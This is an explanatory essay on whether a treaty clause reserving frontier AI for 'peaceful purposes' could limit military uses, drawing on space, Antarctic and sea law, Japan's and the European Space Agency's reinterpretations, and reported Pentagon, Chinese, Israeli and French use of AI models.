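# Whether a peaceful-purposes clause could constrain military applications of frontier AI

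## What a peaceful-purposes clause is and how armed forces use frontier AI

A peaceful-purposes clause is a treaty provision that reserves a place, object, institution or technology for peaceful purposes. Governments have agreed to such clauses for Antarctica, the Moon and the high seas, and nuclear agreements use the same phrase for uranium and plutonium. Armed forces now use some of the most capable AI systems for work ranging from travel paperwork to selecting bombing targets. No treaty in force applies a peaceful-purposes clause to frontier AI, so whether one in an international AI agreement could restrict that work has to be inferred from older treaties, the limits AI companies have set for military customers, and studies of how one state might check another's computers.

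Much of the difficulty comes from the fact that older peaceful-purposes clauses govern things inspectors can physically check. Inspectors in Antarctica can see whether somebody has built a naval base, and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing from a power station's accounts. A frontier AI model is software, so its owner can copy it for military use and still have the original. The same copy can also draft a supply order and then rank targets. Arms-control officials use the term "dual use" for goods with both civilian and military applications. Many goods fit that description, but few can be switched from one use to the other, as an AI model can, with a typed instruction.

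A peaceful-purposes clause on frontier AI would also restrict armed forces more widely than one on Antarctica, unless it covered only a named system or site. A state that keeps its army out of Antarctica can still deploy it everywhere else, but a state that gave up all military use of frontier AI would have to do without the technology in every headquarters and depot it owns.

### The treaty texts

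Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Article I of the text registered with the United Nations (*The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961) begins, "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only." It also prohibits "any measures of a military nature," including military bases and fortifications, maneuvers, and the testing of any type of weapon. The words "inter alia" and "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, so the ban also covers military measures it doesn't name. A second paragraph permits military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, so a navy may fly scientists to Antarctica if the flight supports their research.

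The same treaty's methods for checking compliance depend on its covering a fixed location. Under Article VII, observers may at any time enter any station and inspect any ship or aircraft at a landing point. Each party must also tell the others before it sends military personnel or equipment.

The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, applies much of this language to the Moon but omits most of it for orbit. The second paragraph of Article IV (United Nations, 2002) requires states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there, but allows military personnel for research and other peaceful ends. It has no equivalent of the Antarctic ban on "any measures of a military nature", so there is more room to argue over military activities it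 doesn't list.

Only the first paragraph covers orbit. In it, states undertake not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them in space in any other way. It does not contain the word "peaceful", and neither a spy satellite nor a conventional weapon breaches it. *SPS International Agreements*, an older Space Studies Institute study of the law on power satellites, likewise says that the peaceful-purposes rule covers celestial bodies and "presumably" excludes both Earth orbit and space as such. States have used this gap. In September 2026 Defense One reported that the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, had revealed that the American military has weapons in orbit. Such weapons are still subject to the general rules on force, because Article III of the treaty applies international law, including the UN Charter, to everything that states do in space.

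The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) uses the phrase "peaceful purposes" repeatedly but never defines it. The full text of Article 88 is "The high seas shall be reserved for peaceful purposes" (United Nations, 2015), with no list of banned activities. Article 141 opens the Area, meaning the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction, to use "exclusively for peaceful purposes" by all states (United Nations, *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*). Article 88 does not include the word "exclusively", which leaves lawyers to argue about whether the difference matters.

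Article 301 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in *Part XVI General Provisions*, comes closest to explaining what the convention means by peaceful purposes. Titled "Peaceful uses of the seas", it obliges parties to refrain from any threat or use of force inconsistent with the principles of the UN Charter. It does not ban navies or weapons in themselves. Elsewhere, the convention gives warships and military aircraft a right of hot pursuit, which lets them chase a foreign ship onto the high seas after it has broken a coastal state's laws. The drafters thus expected warships on waters they had reserved for peaceful purposes. But hot pursuit is law enforcement, so the right to it does not establish what else a navy may do there.

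### The two readings and the Charter's rules on force

Lawyers have read "peaceful purposes" in two ways. The non-military reading excludes all military use, including defensive use. The non-aggressive reading excludes only uses that breach the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. For example, Article 88 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes. A destroyer on a routine mid-ocean patrol would violate Article 88 under the non-military reading, but under the non-aggressive reading it would do so only if its government used it for an unlawful threat or attack. The prevailing reading has varied by treaty and by decade.

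The non-aggressive reading takes its content from the Charter of the United Nations, so its effect depends on what that treaty forbids. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain, in their international relations, from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the organization's purposes. Under Article 51, a member that suffers an armed attack keeps its "inherent right" to individual or collective self-defense, so other states may help defend it. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that relies on it must report its actions to the Council immediately. The Council can also order military action under Article 42.

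Most routine military activity falls outside Article 2(4)'s ban on the threat or use of force. A government may buy missiles, train troops and listen to its neighbors' radio traffic without using force, and none of this counts as a threat merely because it makes the army stronger. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that international law limits a state's level of armament only through rules the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. Governments that go to war commonly say they are defending themselves or an ally, and the UN Charter does not require anyone to approve that claim before the fighting starts.

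A clause on AI would presumably be open to the same two readings. An army that used a frontier model to plan the defense of its own border would breach the clause on the non-military reading but comply with it on the non-aggressive reading. On the non-aggressive reading, the planners could also keep using the model in a war, as long as their side's use of force was lawful.

### What a frontier model is

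*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) defines frontier AI as the most advanced, large-scale and capable foundation models. A frontier AI model is therefore one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This dependence on time matters to anyone drafting a treaty because companies release stronger models every few months. A model on the frontier when diplomats sign an agreement may be ordinary by the time parliaments ratify it, yet still be just as useful to an army.

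Engineers train a model by passing huge quantities of text, computer code and images through a network of simple calculations, while a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months, in data centers that are hard to hide.

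Inference means running the trained model. The computer combines a user's request with the model's fixed weights to produce an answer. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, though the total becomes large when millions of people ask for answers all day. The weights are stored as a file. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk.

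An office assistant, an intelligence tool and a targeting system can all run on the same AI model. They differ mostly in the software that engineers build around it. Engineers write standing instructions that set the model's role and what it should refuse. They connect it to stored documents or a live data feed, and may let it operate other programs, such as a search engine or a mapping tool. They then install the system on a particular network, with rules about who may log in.

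Suppose an army uses one model, with the same weights, for three tasks. On an unclassified network, a clerk asks it to turn a page of notes into a travel request. On a secret network, an analyst asks it to translate intercepted messages and summarize what they have in common. In a headquarters, a planning program sends it those summaries with a map and a list of available aircraft, and the model returns a ranked list of places to strike. The planning program is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyzes information or proposes options for a human who decides.

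Engineers can also fine-tune a model, which means briefly training it further on specialized material such as military manuals. Fine-tuning does change the weights and produces a distinctly military version that a treaty could in principle name. But a capable general model can do much military work without fine-tuning.

### What the American military runs

The United States publishes more about its military use of frontier AI than any other large power, and the use it reports has grown quickly. Military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a general-purpose portal. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, described the additions as part of a push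 to expand the use of AI in everyday military work.

Much of that work is ordinary office work. According to Vincent, the Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for unclassified, document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it for chores such as filling out travel forms. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for sensitive but unclassified data. Claude is absent from the portal because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use.

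James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference on 22 September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. By September 2026, he said, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and roughly half a million seemed to be using generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Another official statement that week gave a higher figure, which Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same thing, because the users in a single week should not outnumber everyone who has ever used the service. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried it.

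The Pentagon intends to use frontier models beyond office work, so a treaty that exempted office work would not exempt all of their military uses. Mazol said that the Pentagon would extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which are restricted even more tightly. Some were already in classified use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported the planned removal of one company's models from classified work and the first wide deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. Because the department can replace a supplier within months, it does not depend on any single company's model. This suggests that a clause binding only one developer would leave it able to use others.

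The clearest example of combat use is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that the data company Palantir integrates for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the department launched in 2017. Users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results in a single interface that combines sensor and intelligence feeds (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, took place between those dates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

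That figure comes from an official who was promoting the system, and it does not show how many of the strikes would have happened without it. It also does not measure how much frontier models contributed. Project Maven began with a narrower kind of AI, software that picks out objects in drone video, and Stanley did not say how much that software and the later language models each contributed. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer one such model, Claude, to American intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir's platform, on systems cleared for secret data.

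Maven has expanded in the opposite direction from GenAI.mil, which started with paperwork and is moving into secret work. Maven started with intelligence and targeting, and Stanley listed logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. Edwards notes that it has replaced many older data tools. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. A wider licensing arrangement for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The name of a product is therefore not enough to separate military from harmless uses, because the same product can serve both.

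The sums are large, though not by the standards of weapons programs. The Pentagon raised the ceiling of the Maven contract to more than $1 billion in 2025. That summer it also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. These are maximum values, and the department may have spent less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the military's dealings with the same four companies, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain. So even in the most open of the large military powers, the terms on which the armed forces get these models are not freely available.

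Computing power is currently the scarcest input. Stanley said in September that the department lacked the capacity to run all the AI it wanted, and that it needed models of the right size for each task to reduce the cost of inference. Mazol added that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, a problem specific to armed forces. The department has asked Congress to fund a program called AI Arsenal, under which contractors would operate government-owned data centers. It also wants computing equipment in containers that can travel with troops. If Congress agrees, part of American military AI will run at fixed sites, to which the older clauses could apply, although the containers will move.

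### China, Israel and France

The Chinese military does not publish user counts like the Pentagon's, and outsiders infer its use of AI from research papers, patents and purchasing notices. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body, had built ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions and helping with intelligence work and operational decisions. They made it by fine-tuning Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorized, but it could not take back the downloaded weights.

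Chinese models have since taken the lead in such projects. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from army bodies that year mentioning models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also releases its models' weights. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Such tenders and prototypes show that the army's interest extends well past office work, but they are weak evidence of what its units have in service.

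There is some evidence that Israel has used frontier AI in wartime. The Associated Press reported in February 2025, partly from internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency that the army used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and that staff could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which had access to the models through Microsoft. Translation is ordinarily a harmless use of a language model, but here it was an early step in choosing targets.

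In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company. The agreement gives all the armed services and bodies attached to the ministry access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The government wanted to avoid relying on foreign suppliers for sensitive work.

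## Choosing between the non-military and the non-aggressive reading

If diplomats wrote "peaceful purposes" into an AI agreement without defining it, lawyers would interpret it under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The general rule, in Article 31, is to read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, any later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. A word takes a special meaning if the parties intended one. Under Article 32, lawyers may use the negotiating record and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm a reading or to settle a meaning that Article 31 leaves ambiguous.

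The dictionary meaning of "peaceful" does little to settle whether it means non-military or non-aggressive. Hobe (2015), in *The Meaning of Peaceful Purposes in Article IV*, cites "friendly", "amicable" and "pacific" among its ordinary senses and finds little in the Outer Space Treaty's preamble or structure to narrow them. A sentry guarding a quiet border would be peaceful under the non-aggressive reading but not under the non-military one. The choice therefore depends largely on subsequent practice, which is what the parties do under a treaty after concluding it.

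The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) contains the conclusions of the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, on when such practice counts. Practice can establish the parties' agreement only if they share an understanding of the treaty that they are aware of and accept. Clear, specific and repeated conduct carries more weight. Silence can count as acceptance, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction. Practice by only some of the parties is a weaker, supplementary aid to interpretation.

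The commission concluded that conduct by companies is not subsequent practice, so an AI developer's own ban on weapons work would not determine what a treaty between states means. It also concluded that practice may narrow or widen the range of possible meanings, but that states have not generally recognized a power to amend a treaty by practice. That limit is weak for a word as elastic as "peaceful", because a government that moves from one established reading to the other can always describe the move as interpretation.

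### The legal case for the non-military reading

*Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz 2023) makes the fullest case that "peaceful" in the Outer Space Treaty originally meant non-military. In the disarmament talks of the late 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Italy and Canada all used the word in that sense. President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier in January 1958 to propose that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing military missiles there. By 1964 ten delegations had called for a binding rule to the same effect for all of space. One of them, the United Arab Republic, spoke for 47 states in the Non-Aligned Movement.

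The treaty's negotiators mostly kept to this usage. France described the provision on the Moon as a prohibition of militarization, and the Soviet Union and Belgium spoke of a ban on military use. Hungary had heard that some American authorities took "peaceful" to mean only non-aggressive. It called that meaning improper and asked for a definition, but did not get one.

The treaty's structure also supports Persoz's reading. The UN Charter already applies everywhere in space, so "exclusively for peaceful purposes" would add nothing if it meant only that states must obey the Charter. The superpowers would also have had little reason to refuse when other delegations asked them to extend the phrase to orbit. Persoz infers that they refused because too many states would have understood it as a ban on military satellites. The refusal is good evidence of how most delegations read "peaceful", but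 weaker evidence that the superpowers read it the same way.

The Antarctic Treaty is the other main support, and it can be used to argue for either reading. It expressly bans military measures, and American negotiators said they wanted to model the space treaty on it, which favors the non-military reading. But the drafters left that broad ban out of the space treaty. A lawyer for the non-aggressive reading can reply that they knew the Antarctic wording and would have copied it if they had wanted the same result.

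### The legal case for the non-aggressive reading

The United States stated the non-aggressive reading in December 1962, when its representative, Albert Gore, told a UN committee that outer space should serve only peaceful purposes, "that is, non-aggressive and beneficial" ones. He argued that a space activity should be judged by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter, because there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses of space." This argument served US interests, since the country had launched its first successful Corona spy satellite in 1960 and wanted to keep flying them. But military and non-military uses were in fact hard to separate. For example, a picture of cloud cover is useful to both farmers and bomber pilots.

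The non-aggressive reading gets most of its support from later practice. Hobe reports that the United States, China and India hold it openly and Russia implicitly. He also lists the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as using space for military purposes. Persoz notes that more than 50 states met to discuss a Chinese and Russian proposal to ban weapons in space, and that in the record of the talks, "peaceful purposes" included non-aggressive military use. American doctrine goes furthest, since the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, acknowledged in its 2020 doctrine that the use of space is for peaceful purposes, as War on the Rocks pointed out. In *What Does It Take to Violate Article IV*, Venkatachalam (2021) compares space to the high seas, where the law permits military use short of aggression.

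France moved from the non-military reading to the non-aggressive one. It had called the 1967 treaty a ban on militarization, but when it signed the later Moon Agreement in January 1980, it declared that the peaceful-use article merely reaffirmed the Charter's prohibition of force. No other government reacted. Persoz warns against treating that silence as acceptance, because many governments had no space program and too few officials to monitor every declaration, and those still interested in the agreement were arguing about mining rights. She would give subsequent practice less weight in security matters generally, since a powerful state's rivals often copy its conduct out of fear, not because they agree with its view of the law.

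Hobe considers the non-aggressive reading indisputable because of state practice, but that is too strong for the Moon. Nearly all the practice he describes took place in orbit, where the treaty's peaceful-purposes clause does not apply, so a state's use of spy satellites is weak evidence of how it reads a clause about the Moon. He also gives most weight to the practice of the leading space powers and cites the International Court of Justice in support, but the court was discussing customary law, not the agreement of all parties to a treaty.

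Specialists still disagree about whether the treaty bans all military activity on the Moon. In *Peaceful Purposes* (Cesari, Blount and Salmeri, 2025), a collection from the International Institute of Space Law, Salmeri says everyone agrees that the treaty outlaws all military activity on celestial bodies, even for defense, but Hobe's article alone shows that the agreement is not universal. The *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (edited by Jakhu and Freeland, 2022) contains rules on which a group of experts reached consensus after six years of work. Under these rules, states may conduct military activities in space generally, but military activities on the Moon "are forbidden as provided in the Outer Space Treaty". Referring to the treaty lets the experts agree without deciding whether the ban extends beyond the bases, weapons tests and maneuvers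 that the treaty lists.

Several armed forces already use frontier AI, much as militaries were already using orbit in 1967. An interpreter could consider this use under Article 32 as one of the circumstances in which states concluded the agreement. It would be hard to persuade a tribunal that governments had renounced all such use by agreeing to the undefined word "peaceful".

### Japan, 1969 to 2008

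Japan at first restricted itself more than the Outer Space Treaty required. On 9 May 1969, the lower house of the Diet, its parliament, resolved that the country should launch objects into space for peaceful purposes only. Japanese governments read "peaceful" as non-military, in keeping with Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, therefore could not develop satellites. Manriquez observes in *Japan's Space Law Revision* that such a resolution binds less firmly than a statute. The resolution was also domestic, so Japanese officials could reinterpret it without any other state's consent.

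Japan adopted what amounts to a general-use exception in 1985, after it had begun the purchases that needed justifying. Wilson, an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, recounts that the government started buying American Landsat images in 1984 for several users, including its Defense Agency. On 6 February 1985 it told the lower house's budget committee that "peaceful" still meant non-military, but that its peaceful-purposes resolution should not stop the Self-Defense Forces from using general satellites such as Inmarsat and Intelsat, which carried ordinary communications. *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy*, published by the Stockholm institute ISDP, sets out this position. Officials reasoned that the forces could use a satellite of a kind already common in civilian life, an argument that became known as the generalization theory.

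The exception soon covered more than rented telephone links. On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and the cabinet decided to build reconnaissance satellites. Funding rose from about 5 million yen for preliminary research to 6.8 billion yen for fiscal 1999. To stay within the 1985 view, the government accepted that the satellites would be no more sophisticated than those on the commercial market and that the Self-Defense Forces would not own or operate them. The first two were launched on 28 March 2003, and the system's optical cameras could make out objects about a meter across. The satellites were under the cabinet's authority, but the military still used the images. By April 2007 Japan had spent more than 500 billion yen on the program, about $4.2 billion at the time.

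The old reading still barred Japan from building sharper cameras. It also barred early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch, because Japanese rules treated them as plainly military. These restrictions were serious for a country within range of North Korean missiles, and they became the main argument for change. Supporters of a new law also pointed to China's destruction of one of its own satellites in a weapons test in January 2007. Industry wanted military orders, and Takeo Kawamura, a former science minister who led the effort, warned that Japan's space industry would fall behind those of China and India.

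Japan's Diet passed the Basic Space Law on 21 May 2008. The law directed the state to use space for national security as well as international peace, and so adopted the non-aggressive reading that other space powers already held. Akimoto (2020) records in *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy and the Japan-US Alliance* that the largest opposition party voted for the law. In 2012 the government lifted a ban on defense work by JAXA, the civilian space agency, and in 2020 it set up a military space squadron with 20 personnel.

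Critics regard the law as the end of a long evasion. *Transformation of Japanese Space Policy*, written in 2009, describes two decades in which military activity entered the space program despite the official principle. Wilson is more sympathetic to the policy but also describes small decisions that made the limit on military use less clear. The Space Review's *From pacifism to pragmatism* defends the result as a balance between security and restraint. The critics are right that the exception had already allowed much military use before 2008, although the Diet at least made the final change in public and by a vote.

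### The European Space Agency

Japan needed a new law to change its reading, but the members of the European Space Agency (ESA) changed theirs by approving a budget. Article II of the agency's convention, signed in 1975, commits it to cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". For most of its history the agency presented itself as purely civilian and disavowed any link with defense. Hobe remarked in 2015 that members had already somewhat diluted the agency's strict non-military reading.

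Ministers meeting in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 approved €22.3 billion in contributions to ESA, the largest in the agency's history. According to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025), €1.35 billion of the new three-year budget was for European Resilience from Space, the first ESA initiative to support its members' defense programs. ESA (2025) announced a "clear mandate" to use space applications for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change, though members did not amend the agency's convention.

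The agency's director general, Aschbacher, had given the reasons a month earlier in *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*. He cited Russian drones in European airspace, the jamming of satellite navigation and wavering American support. He said Europe's national reconnaissance satellites could not meet demand in a severe crisis, so states should pool their spare capacity. The planned system, whose technologies include AI, would provide intelligence, navigation and secure communications to military and civilian users, and would photograph the same spot at intervals of under 30 minutes. Aschbacher also said that "no new legal or international agreements are required". That would save time, and the first satellites could fly as early as 2028.

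Parsonson, writing in *Europe in Space*, asked the agency how this fitted its convention. The agency replied that it and its members had consistently read the phrase as prohibiting only aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace. That reply is hard to reconcile with the announcement of a historic change, though a defender could answer that the law had always allowed defense work and only the policy was new. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson consulted, thought the agency's position was sound. She said it had kept out of security and defense in its early years but had taken part for at least the past two decades, through programs its members voted on.

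ESA's position is stronger under the Vienna rules than that of the states that put military satellites in orbit. The commission's conclusions apply to the founding treaties of international organizations and allow an organization's own practice to help interpret them. ESA's 23 member states are all parties to the convention and decide on its programs together. Agreement among them is much easier to show than agreement among the more than one hundred parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

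Parsonson accepts that Europe needs the new capabilities but argues that pursuing them harms ESA's other work. Members pledged €166.63 million for the initiative's Earth-observation element, against a target of €100 million, but offered just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion ESA had sought for human and robotic exploration. The figures do not prove that defense took money from exploration, whose funding is voluntary and had previously been lower. Parsonson also fears that an enemy might attack equipment that serves both soldiers and civilians. A Hezbollah missile had recently hit a commercial satellite ground station in Israel, which Hezbollah described as an Israeli military site, though he found no sign of a threat to ESA's own facilities.

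An international AI laboratory with a similar founding treaty could change in the same way. Its members could promise exclusively peaceful research, wait until the security situation worsened, and then fund defensive cyber tools or intelligence analysis under the original wording.

### A general-use exception applied to AI

Applied to AI, the general-use exception in Japan's 1985 compromise would cover almost every commercial model. Civilians use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok every day, so the versions on the Pentagon's portal would qualify as readily as Inmarsat did. The compromise might still attract someone drafting an AI clause, because it would keep the non-military reading without the absurd result of denying armies a writing assistant that every other office has.

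To the extent that the exception worked in Japan, it did so because the type of satellite limited what the military could do with it. A communications satellite can carry an order to fire but cannot detect a missile launch. A general-purpose model has few such limits. The exception applies to a product regardless of the task, so if it let the military use a model to translate manuals, it would also let the military use the same model to rank targets.

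Japan's two additional conditions would not restore much of the restriction. The commercial standard limited Japan's reconnaissance because American military satellites took much sharper pictures than anything on the market. In frontier AI, companies sell their leading models to civilian customers, so an army held to the commercial standard would still have some of the best systems available. A ban on military ownership and operation would have more effect on France, which runs Mistral's models on infrastructure it controls, and on the government-owned data centers that the Pentagon wants. Other armed forces could comply by paying for access to models on a company's servers, much as Japan's military received images from satellites that the cabinet office ran.

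The exception would still exclude a model fine-tuned on classified targeting data and the software that connects a model to a weapon, because neither has a civilian equivalent. Governments would contest even these exclusions, since companies sell fine-tuning as an ordinary service to banks and hospitals. An exception for particular tasks, such as payroll or medical care, would be harder to dispute than one based on how widely people use a product.

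### The drafter's choice

Leaving "peaceful" undefined in an AI agreement would in practice favor the non-aggressive reading. The main military powers already apply that reading to space, and they would interpret an AI agreement the same way. Drafters who want the non-military reading therefore have to write it into the text, as the drafters of the Antarctic Treaty did. They should also object in writing if a state signs with a declaration like France's, so that nobody can later present their silence as consent.

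The strongest reason to choose the non-military reading is that it would add to existing law by restricting preparations for war as well as unlawful attacks. An inspector who found a model in a targeting cell would not have to decide who had started the war. Unless the text made an exception, this reading would also prohibit a model that translates a field hospital's instructions. Gore's complaint about dividing military from civilian uses applies more strongly to AI than it did to satellites, because both uses can run on identical files. What states would give up under this reading depends on how much the clause covers, and they would give up far more with a general-purpose technology than they did in Antarctica.

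The non-aggressive reading avoids that problem. It permits intelligence, logistics and lawful self-defense, so states could sign without dismantling systems they already use, and nobody would have to sort a general-purpose model's tasks into military and civilian. But it prohibits almost nothing that the UN Charter does not already prohibit, which is why Persoz describes the principle in space law as emptied of its substance. It also inherits the Charter's disputes about what counts as force and when self-defense begins. It could still have some use if the AI agreement added its own consequences for breaching the Charter, such as loss of access to shared computing.

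Some lawyers look for wording between the two. Phan, writing about space on a law review's website, proposes that the General Assembly define peaceful purposes as non-hostile and non-aggressive activities that involve no threat or use of force against any state's "national security or sovereignty". Phan gives the deployment of conventional weapons as an example of such a threat. This definition goes further than the Charter, which does not forbid states to deploy weapons. If applied to AI, it might cover a model installed in a missile battery, but it would probably not cover intelligence analysis or war planning. Two rivals could also each claim that the other's AI threatened their national security. A drafter who wants to prohibit some military uses and permit others would do better to name them.

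## Sorting military uses of frontier AI under each reading

A drafter who wants to name prohibited uses has to sort them by task, because the same model can do several tasks. According to CPO Magazine, the Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that the military used Claude to condense information for analysts and to plan logistics.

The table gives the likely answer for nine military tasks under each reading. No court has applied either reading to AI, so the entries are inferences from how the older treaties and the UN Charter work.

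| Use of the model | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and logistics | Breach if "military" depends on the user; if it depends on the task, payroll is probably no breach but ammunition supply is | No breach, except in support of an unlawful attack |
| Translation and intelligence analysis | Breach when soldiers do it for an operation; disputed when a civilian agency does it | No breach in peacetime; in war, depends on whether the operation is lawful |
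| Patching military networks | Disputed | No breach in almost all cases |
| Cyber attack | Breach when armed forces do it; disputed for a civilian agency | Breach only if the attack amounts to unlawful force |
| Operational planning | Breach | Depends on the operation |
| Target recommendation | Breach | No breach in self-defense; breach in aggression |
| Guidance of autonomous weapons | Breach | No breach in self-defense; breach in aggression |
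| Support to nuclear command | Breach | Unsettled |
| Weapons design | Breach when armed forces do it; disputed for a private company | No breach, though other treaties ban some weapons |

Planning, targeting, weapons guidance and nuclear command are military on any sensible definition when an army does them. Even so, a clause limited to frontier AI might miss much of the guidance software. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*), but a drone of that size carries far less computing power than a frontier model needs. The clause would more easily cover a large model at headquarters that assigns drones to targets.

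Nuclear command includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the communications that carry orders, as well as the decision to launch. Several nuclear-armed states say they do not intend to bring AI into decisions about nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). But AI may still assist the people who decide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points to the 2022 American strategy for linking the command systems of all the armed services. The strategy relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network. The non-military reading would prohibit such AI support even if a human made every decision.

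Whether the non-aggressive reading would permit using frontier AI in nuclear command is unclear because the law on nuclear weapons is itself unsettled. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defense, with its survival at stake. The non-aggressive reading generally permits weapons design, because building a weapon is not usually a use or threat of force. Using a model to develop a nerve agent for war would still breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, regardless of the AI agreement.

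### Three tests of "military"

The non-military reading requires a definition of military use. A drafter could base that definition on who uses the model, what function it serves, or what effects its use has.

The user test is the simplest. Fujimoto and Benz apply it by defining military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. Persi Paoli and colleagues likewise place finance and procurement software within the military domain whenever armed forces use it. Outsiders can usually tell whether an organization belongs to the armed forces, which makes the test attractive for checking compliance. But Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that some armies help the police, guard borders or deliver medical supplies to rural areas, while others keep mainly to defense. Under the user test, a state whose army handles flood relief could not use a frontier model to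 plan it, but a neighbor with a civilian relief agency could.

The function test sorts military uses by task. In one version, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose closer oversight of any system that depends on modern machine learning, poses risks specific to AI, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human approves the result. These criteria cover targeting assistants and armed drones but not payroll software. Although the proposal is for oversight rather than a ban, a treaty could use the same criteria for either.

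An effect test classifies a use by its results. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) takes this approach from the law on weapons reviews, which considers a weapon's effects and foreseeable use as well as its physical makeup. On this view, a model can become a weapon when people intentionally develop, modify or deploy it to produce military effects, but its architecture and training compute don't make it one. Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, proposes a narrower agreement for space that would prohibit listed harmful results such as orbital debris, uncontrolled autonomous attacks and the suppression of signals. Debris is easier to identify than a military purpose, but by the time it exists the harm has happened, so such a rule does little to limit preparation.

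An army hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' records would breach the clause under the user test, because the user is military, but not under the function test, because the function is medical. The result under the effect test depends on which effects count. The hospital may keep its model if only damage to an enemy counts, but not if any gain in military strength does, because a patient may be a tank driver who recovers and returns to the front. The law of war supports the function test here, since the Geneva Conventions protect military hospitals from attack as long as nobody uses them to harm the enemy.

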